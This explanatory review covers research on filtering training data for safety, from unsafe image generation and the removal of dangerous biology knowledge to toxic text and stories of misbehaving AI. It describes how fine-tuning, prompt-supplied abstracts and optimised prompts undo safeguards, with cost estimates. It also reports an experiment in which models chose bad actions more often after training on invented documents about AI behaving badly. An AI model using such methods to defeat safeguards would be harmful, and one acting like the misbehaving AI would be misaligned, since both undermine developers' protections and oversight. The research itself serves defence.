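The filtered model's 16.6% rate may be due to unsafe pictures in its training data that LlavaGuard missed. The researchers therefore built a stricter dataset from only the pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe, discarding another 14.7%. The rate fell to 13.6%. When they compared two smaller datasets of equal size, the rate was 13.8% with the stricter filter and 15.3% with the ordinary one. These differences could be due to chance, because the ordinary filtered model's average ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% depending on its random starting point.

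Friedrich and colleagues argue that missed pictures are far too few to explain the remaining unsafe output, because a majority of the other classifiers judged only 1% of the pictures LlavaGuard had passed to be unsafe. Their own results weaken this argument, since they show that a 1.2% share of unsafe pictures raises unsafe output by four points. The stricter dataset is better evidence. It contained no picture that any of the four classifiers had flagged as suspicious, and most of the unsafe output remained.

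They also tested whether the remainder came from using AI-generated training data. They trained a model on 1.49 million real photographs from *MONET*, after removing the 0.9% that LlavaGuard flagged. Its rate was 23.1%, higher than that of any filtered model trained on generated pictures. But they trained no model on the unfiltered photographs for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering helps with the kind of data most developers use. The filters also disagreed about which photographs were unsafe. *MONET*'s own safety scores flagged none of these photographs at a threshold of 0.5, while at least one of the four classifiers flagged 6.1% of them.

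Another possible source is the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. The researchers used a ready-made one that had learned from other data, so their filter could not affect it. Replacing it made a large difference:

| Text encoder | Unsafe output, filtered data | Unsafe output, unaltered data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the original) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
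| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP that its developers retrained to ignore unsafe meanings. With the unaltered data, switching from CLIP to SafeCLIP lowered the rate by 5.5 points. Filtering the data and keeping CLIP lowered it by 3.8 points, and doing both lowered it the most.

In May, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the whole remainder to the text encoder. They withdrew that claim in the November version, after they removed a pattern in the encoder's numbers that distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones and the rate of unsafe output did not fall. The rate also never reached zero with SafeCLIP. They now think the image generator combines things it learned from safe pictures into unsafe ones. For example, a model that has seen people, kitchen knives and red paint may be able to draw a stabbing.

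Their evidence for this is indirect, because they ruled out other explanations but did not observe the combining itself. Other researchers have observed it in harmless cases. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, trained a model on handwritten digits in which 0 to 4 were always thin, while 5 to 9 could be thin or thick. They had designed it to learn thickness separately from the digit, and it could draw a thick 3 without having seen one. Creţu and colleagues ran a test more directly related to safety, using a harmless substitute for abuse imagery. Models could still draw children together with another feature after pictures of children had been filtered from their training data. But the best detector they tried had found only 94% of those pictures, so some of this ability probably came from the ones the filter missed.

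Some of the images still flagged after filtering may be safe. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) compared LlavaGuard, combined with a nudity detector, with the majority vote of three people on 250 images. The software wrongly flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. If LlavaGuard made errors at those rates on the prompts that sought unsafe images, about half of the filtered model's flagged images would be harmless. LlavaGuard flagged only about 1% of the images made from harmless prompts, so it must wrongly flag far fewer than 10% of ordinary images. But it could still wrongly flag a large share of grim but acceptable images, which prompts seeking unsafe images are more likely to produce.

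A rate based on one picture per prompt can also understate what a persistent user could get. When Friedrich and colleagues had the filtered model generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, about 40% produced one on some attempts, and 2% produced one on every attempt.

### Fine-tuning on harmless pictures

Developers usually fine-tune an image generator after pre-training to make its pictures look better. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 attractive pictures that the four classifiers had labeled safe, and unsafe output rose for every model.

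| Unsafe share of pre-training images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

The researchers stress that fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the cleanest and dirtiest models only from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The gap between the models trained on the filtered data and the unaltered collection is more relevant to a developer, and it shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. Fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the benefit of filtering, and the remaining gap is small enough to be partly chance.

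The fine-tuning was extreme, since the model went through the same few pictures about 1,600 times. But a run one twentieth as long raised the filtered model's rate by the same 8.7 points, so the repetition can't be the whole cause. The rate for the model with SafeCLIP also rose, from 9.2% to 18.6% on a sample of the prompts, although that model was still safer than the original.

Other researchers had seen harmless fine-tuning weaken different safeguards. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) describes how fine-tuning brought back content that developers had suppressed in a finished model. Alam and colleagues tested 11 suppression methods and found that many failed after ordinary fine-tuning, though two still worked well. Fine-tuning usually improved the pictures and made them follow the prompts more closely, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the problem.

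Those models had learned the unsafe material before anyone suppressed it, and fine-tuning may have brought it back. That explanation doesn't fit the filtered model, which was trained without the flagged pictures. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made it better at drawing in general, including drawing unsafe things. If so, the loss of safety is partly a side effect of improving the product, and a developer can't avoid it just by checking the fine-tuning data.

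Greater skill is probably not the only cause of such changes. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) compared image generators with faster versions that draw a picture in a few steps instead of dozens. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced nudity for 24.3% of explicit prompts, and its fast version for 32.3%. A fast version of FLUX that Ziv and Sharif trained themselves showed a similar rise. Both fast versions scored slightly lower on a test of ordinary picture quality, so they had become less safe without becoming better. Developers therefore have to measure safety after every change, on the version they intend to release.

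Fine-tuning on unsafe images is a separate danger. Creţu and colleagues found that it could teach an image generator a subject absent from its original training data. By contrast, some language models trained without dangerous biological texts have resisted long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge.

### An experiment in which filtering removed almost everything

Sundara Rajan and colleagues at Adobe Research and the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a similar comparison in October 2026 with a very different result. They used CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images, and chose 11 kinds of content to restrict. Six involved weapons, children or protected characters, and five were harmless subjects added as a test. About 38% of the images contained at least one of the 11.

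The researchers trained one model on all the pictures, another without the restricted ones, and a third with a part that developers can remove. During the third model's training, software splits the caption of each restricted picture into two descriptions. One names the restricted thing, such as "an assault rifle", and the other covers the rest, such as "a dark object resting on sand". The removable part learns from the first description and the rest of the model learns from the second. The developer deletes the removable part before using the model.

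| Model | Drew the restricted content when asked | Quality score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 29.06% | 84.21 |
| Trained on filtered data | 0.11% | 79.30 |
| With a removable part | 1.63% | 82.31 |

Filtering almost eliminated the restricted content here but removed only about a fifth of the unsafe output in the earlier experiment, probably mainly because the prompts differed. The prompts here named particular things, such as a certain cartoon character, which a model is unlikely to draw if it wasn't trained on images of them. "Violence" covers many kinds of scenes, and a model could put many of them together from ordinary parts. This fits the earlier finding that filtering reduced nudity more than violence or hate.

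Removing 38% of the pictures lowered the quality score by nearly five points, so the earlier finding of no measurable loss shouldn't be applied to filters that delete a large part of the data. The removable part recovered more than half of the lost quality, but it let through about 15 times as much restricted content as filtering did. It also requires the developer to know before training what to restrict. For content as serious as child abuse imagery, the stricter filter would be the better choice, and deliberately training any part of a model on such images would be illegal in most countries.

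### Newer image generators and unsafe output

Friedrich and colleagues also compared image generators released since 2022, from early versions of Stable Diffusion to FLUX.2. The newer ones tended to produce unsafe images more often. Images of self-harm became more frequent, while the rate of nudity stayed roughly level.

Developers filtering out nudity but leaving most other categories alone would explain that pattern, but the comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in many other ways and most developers don't publish their data. Newer models also follow prompts more closely and produce more realistic images, which would raise the measured rates even if their data were no worse. Size alone may matter less. When the researchers trained a version of their own model with three times as many weights, 16.3% of its output was unsafe with filtered data and 19.7% with unaltered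 data, almost the same as for the smaller model. Both models are small by current standards.

The trend also depends on what counts as unsafe. Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that, in outside evaluations, its FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities to serious risks as other leading open-weight image generators. The company concentrates on abuse imagery and sexual fakes of real people, while LlavaGuard also flags weapons and disasters, so a model can do well on the narrower test and badly on the broader one.

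Friedrich and colleagues make this point in their paper. It is fair, but it also suits Friedrich's employer, which provided some of the computing power. The models, pictures and labels are available to researchers on request, so another group could have people judge a sample of the pictures. This would help settle how much of the filtered model's 16.6% is really unsafe.

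## Removing dangerous biological knowledge from language models

Filtering might work better against dangerous knowledge than against violent pictures. Image generators seem able to combine what they learned from safe pictures into unsafe ones, but a language model can't work out the details of a virology experiment so easily, because they are precise facts that appear in a small share of texts. Most of the evidence comes from biology, where developers worry that a model could help somebody make a weapon.

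O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text on sensitive biology. They were mainly interested in open-weight models. To avoid working with dangerous material, they measured "proxy" knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about virology and laboratory methods. The answers are harmless in themselves, but learning them brings someone closer to dangerous knowledge.

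### The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*

The filter's first stage is a blocklist. An AI model read 15,231 papers on sensitive topics and picked out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The researchers then dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks.

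The second stage is a classifier that selects which of the documents caught by the blocklist to delete. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had an AI model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other forms. They set a very low threshold of 0.0105, so that the classifier would miss fewer dangerous documents, at the expense of deleting more harmless ones.

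A developer can also skip the classifier and delete everything the blocklist catches. O'Brien and colleagues tried several combinations of the blocklist and classifier. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text (about 410 million documents), then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and worked questions. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist in both stages. The "weak" filter used only the blocklist on the web text but added the classifier in the final stage.

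Creating and running the fullest version of the filter took 0.83% as many calculations as training a model, and the weak version took 0.61%. The share of chip time was larger, because filtering occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 for one training run. The chips may have been idle for much of that time while ordinary processors searched for keywords. A developer can reuse the filtered data for later models.

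The blocklist removed far more than it needed to. In a test on labelled documents, it had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. Its precision was probably lower on the real web, where sensitive papers are much rarer. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the web documents, or about 34.5 million. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduced this to 0.94%, which means that about one in nine of the documents caught by the blocklist also met the classifier's threshold.

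### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice scores can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that gives the model each answer separately. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each one and picks the most probable answer.

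| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Final-stage documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Sensitive biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Sensitive biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but kept around half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were visible. Some of that advantage may come from remaining shortcuts for spotting the right option rather than knowledge of biology.

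General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

These were weak models even for their size. On the same multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model from Meta, scored about 65%. A more capable model might infer more from the biology left in its training data. The tests also cover only facts, while someone making a weapon would need help with planning and laboratory work as well.

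### How well the filtering survived fine-tuning

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two methods worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the answer options were hidden.

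O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the sensitive papers for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as the models with safeguards added after training. In earlier studies by other researchers, such safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also undo safeguards, which matters because companies often adapt open-weight models to their own documents. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on sensitive biology. In the image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, however, harmless fine-tuning undid much of the benefit of filtering. Perhaps the results differ because a model can assemble a violent picture from ordinary parts but can't assemble missing facts that way.

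Still, 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training material than running the extra steps, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They calculate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. The two estimates are compatible because the first is mostly the price of data and the second covers only computing. The protection that filtering gives therefore depends on how hard the missing texts are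 to find.

For some biological models, the data removed by filtering are easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from words. They trained versions with up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model. Because public databases contain a great many viral sequences, filtering is a much weaker barrier for this kind of model than it appears in tests done before fine-tuning.

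### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. This is a serious limit of filtering, because many models can now look up information on the web.

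The researchers propose using several safeguards together. Filtering alone left the models able to use the abstracts, but circuit breaking made them bad at it. Filtering also resists the fine-tuning that defeats circuit breaking. The combination did best across the attacks they tried, but every defence failed when they fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract.

They also argue that a model with a search tool adds little danger, since a person could run the same search. This is less convincing for a capable model, which might explain a difficult paper or connect several of them. The weakness could be useful, though, to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could train a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it has vetted.

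As another safeguard, the researchers rewrote the sensitive papers with false information and trained filtered models on them, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This gave no convincing improvement, and the models' scores on some tests of sensitive biology went up.

### Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents

The *Deep Ignorance* filter deleted some documents that had almost nothing to do with biology, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software. A better classifier would keep these, but it would not solve the harder problem of documents that contain both useful and dangerous biology.

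A 1,000-word article about influenza might spend 950 words on how the virus spreads and how vaccines work, and 50 on a sensitive laboratory method. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole article. A filter that judged each word, catching 90% of the sensitive ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the rest, would flag 45 of the 50 sensitive words and 19 of the other 950.

| Filter | Sensitive words left | Useful words lost |
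|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Deletes the whole document | 0 | 950 |
| Deletes single words | 5 | 19 |

The document filter removes 19 useful words for every sensitive one. The word filter removes less than one useful word per sensitive word, but it misses a few sensitive words.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this approach on individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

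Rathi and Radford first needed a label for every token. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and found 600 that responded to medical subjects. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that the filter would catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just its last word. Running the autoencoder over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token.

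They then tried two ways of filtering. In loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens, but the training software ignores the model's errors in predicting them. In removal, the software also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never receives it. Removal gives stronger protection but leaves gaps in the text.

For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than filtering documents. Token filtering also became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

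The gap between the two methods is impressive, but the figure of 7,000 is less certain. The largest model used only hundreds of times as much computing as the smallest, so Rathi and Radford probably got the figure by extending a trend beyond the models they trained. Measuring prediction error also favors a method that works directly on prediction. Other tests support the result. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and an AI judge rated the token-filtered models' written answers correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's. Scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

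The best classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first few extra errors did the most harm. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, because a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. Doing so reduces the model's general ability somewhat and requires more computing.

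Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens. Such coarse labels would help with dangerous subjects, where experts may have time to label documents but not every word.

Filtering could make a model harder to control if it no longer recognised the subjects it should refuse to discuss. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

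### Confining a subject to weights that developers can delete

Sundara Rajan and colleagues built a removable part into an image generator, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do much the same for language models in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They keep the sensitive text in the training data but direct what the model learns from it into a small set of reserved weights, which they set to zero after training.

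How the weights change during training depends on the label of each text:

| Label of the text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive subject | Adjusted | Used but not adjusted |
| Clearly another subject | Switched off | Adjusted |
| Uncertain | Adjusted | Adjusted |

The training in the middle row teaches the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does little damage. The method's advantage over filtering comes from the bottom row. Once the reserved weights start to specialise in the sensitive subject, they also take up most of what the model learns from unlabelled sensitive text.

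Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

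A more realistic test aimed to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. One filter deleted the biology articles, and a stricter one also deleted those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general ability, the model with reserved weights had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. It also retained more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. It needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

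If the labels were perfect, there would be little reason to accept that drawback, because an ordinary filter would work at least as well. The experiments are also very small by current standards, and they measured only how well the models predicted text. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to have the same weakness to information in the prompt.

Others have since extended the idea. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with a separate removable module for each sensitive subject. One training run approximates five separately filtered models, and a developer could leave the biology module in place for vetted researchers. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights in a similar way, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier work. But the experiment was meant to remove bad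 behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about removing biological knowledge during pre-training.

### How the methods compare when someone tries to restore the knowledge

All three teams measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo their method, compared with undoing a safeguard added after training.

| Experiment | Method | Fine-tuning needed, as a multiple of the later safeguard |
|---|---|---|
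| O'Brien and colleagues | Document filtering | More than 10 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Deleting biology articles | 6.5 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Reserved weights | 7 |
| Rathi and Radford | Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford | Token loss masking | 3 |
| Rathi and Radford | Token removal | 13 |

Every method beat the later safeguard, but document filtering's advantage ranged from very large to almost nothing. The teams used different subjects, model sizes and later safeguards, so rows from different experiments can't be ranked against each other. Within individual experiments, token removal clearly beat document filtering, while reserved weights were only about as durable as deleting articles.

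Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by filtering the data and also repeatedly adjusting the weights during pre-training to increase the model's errors on medical text. Restoring the knowledge in a model with 1 billion weights then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If that holds for larger models, it would make an attack considerably more expensive, although an attacker may still be able to afford 20 times the cost if the original attack cost only $100.

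### What developers disclose about their filters

By August 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pre-training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them gave precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) states that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material when training gpt-oss, its open-weight language model. The company also cut several biology datasets by about half. Halving a dataset is a weak way to remove a particular fact. If OpenAI dropped half the documents at random, a fact that appeared in three documents would have a seven in eight chance of remaining in at least one.

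In November 2026 the company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and promises future filters tailored to individual harms, but doesn't mention a filter for biology. Beam scored 52% on a test of practical virology, while human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection judged the added risk to be limited, partly because comparable open models were already available. That may be right about Beam alone, but if every developer reasons this way, none has much incentive to be the first to filter.

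Developers of specialised biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the data for ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. Outsiders can test these claims because they know which knowledge should be missing.

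With most language models, outsiders can't check whether filtering kept dangerous biology out of the model. A model that answers questions about the subject poorly may lack the knowledge, or its training may have suppressed it. Researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model and see how quickly the knowledge returns. A return within a few hundred steps would suggest that the model had the knowledge all along. Outsiders usually can't run this test on a model that stays on a company's servers. In either case, they can't measure what share of the dangerous material the filter caught or find out what useful biology it deleted, and the summaries of training data that European law requires don't include this information.

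Some secrecy is reasonable. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the documents they had removed, since a ready-made collection of sensitive biology documents would save an attacker much of the work. A developer could still publish the share of documents removed, the filter's error rates on a test set, and scores for a small model trained with and without the filter. Such figures would probably look better for biology than for toxicity, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower kinds of behaviour.

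## Removing toxic text and examples of bad conduct from language models

Developers also filter out examples of bad conduct, such as insults, hate speech and, more recently, stories about AI systems that deceive people. This differs from filtering out text about biology, because a model that has read few insults can still produce them and may be worse at recognising them.

### The blocklist for C4

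C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers used to train language models such as T5. Its makers deleted every page that contained even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", regardless of the page's topic. The list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

The list includes "sex", so the filter would delete a clinic's whole page for containing the sentence "The clinic offers free advice on safe sex". It would keep the sentence "People like that shouldn't be allowed to live on our street" because it contains no obscene word.

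*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion). A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest.

The researchers sorted 100,000 deleted pages into groups by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual groups, while other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be missing from C4. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless.

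Dodge and colleagues also used software to estimate each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The software was trained on tweets and may misjudge web pages, but the gap is very large. Nobody set out to remove this material, or the pictures of women that OpenAI's image filter deleted.

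But the blocklist explains only part of the shortage. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in C4, and restoring everything the list deleted would raise that to only about 0.11%. The rest must come from the web itself, the way it was copied, C4's other filters or errors in the dialect software.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data. That is good advice when the list alone decides which pages to remove. A list does less damage when it only selects pages for a classifier to examine, as in some versions of the *Deep Ignorance* filter, because the classifier can keep a harmless page, such as a clinic's, that contains a listed word.

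### Adding toxic text so that a model is easier to detoxify

Even an accurate filter for toxic text may have a drawback. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on a constant amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mixture.

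They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activity away from that direction as the model writes. Another was DPO, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers.

The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts that include hostile text about minorities. It also gives each model's error in predicting ordinary text, which rises if a treatment damages general ability.

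| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, no 4chan | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

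The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment, although the difference was small for two of the treatments. Its score of 2.6 came from strong steering, which also badly damaged its predictions. Weak steering is better evidence, because it made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, with much less damage.

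Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. With more 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the steered model trained without any.

Li and colleagues think that toxic examples help a model store toxicity separately from other concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so their directions overlap. The researchers measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept *i* as

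E*ᵢ* = the largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| for any other concept *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and a value of 1 means that it shares one completely. In a tiny model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity overlaps with, say, the discussion of religion, steering a model away from one also disturbs the other.

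The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity were only about one percentage point better at detecting toxic text when 4chan made up a quarter of the training data, although the gain was greater in the parts of the model that matter most for steering.

These results are more reassuring for a company that runs its own model and can apply steering every time than for one that releases the weights, since anyone can then run the more toxic model without steering. Steering also gave limited protection against prompts optimised to defeat safeguards. These still worked 38.5% of the time on the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 prompts.

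### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can also rewrite a harmful page to keep its subject but not its wording. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those with scores of 1 to 3. They turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned the dialogues into articles, which they call moral education.

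One of their examples starts with a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynching was a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism. Such rewriting can lose or invent facts. The published part of this conversation leaves out Duluth and 1920, and it describes the victims hanging from trees, which the original page does not mention.

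The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights, then trained them all in the same way to refuse harmful requests. At that point the models looked about equally safe. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
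| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly easier to misuse than no filtering did. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it hasn't seen. They may be right, but the later rows are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the test measures refusal. A model that has read many more refusals should do better whether or not it needed to learn about harm.

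Their last measure was to leave some harmful text in the data and scatter a warning tag through it. When the finished model writes, software generates several continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. With all the measures together, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded. When the researchers introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, about 30% did, so the model seems to need to learn early in training to associate the tag with harmful text.

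How early to introduce safety interventions depends on how the developer will use the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They used only safe pages until they introduced the other material, which they did after 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training, or never.

With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe at the end of pre-training, and the models given the other material from 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing it at 20% worked best. But when software used the warning tags to choose between continuations, including the tags from the beginning worked best.

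Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language first, while the tags become more reliable with repetition. A model that starts on the safety material later also reads less of it, which complicates the comparison, but models that read more of it were not always safer. A company that controls how its model generates text could therefore introduce the material from the beginning of training. The developer of an open-weight model can't make users apply the tags, so starting about 20% of the way through looks more sensible.

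### Stories about AI systems that misbehave

The web contains many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that lie or seize power. A model that learns from these how an AI is expected to behave might behave that way when told it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights.

The researchers used a blocklist to remove most text about AI from one model's pre-training data. This took out 9.3% of the data, which they replaced with repeats of other pages. For two other models, they kept all the data and added invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the data. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, divided into two sets. The added documents covered the situations in only the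 first set.

| Pre-training data | Bad action chosen, first set | Bad action chosen, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Here, unlike in the experiments on toxic text, filtering alone made the model behave better. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for good conduct. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and also filtering the data brought no clear further benefit. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they also show what to avoid.

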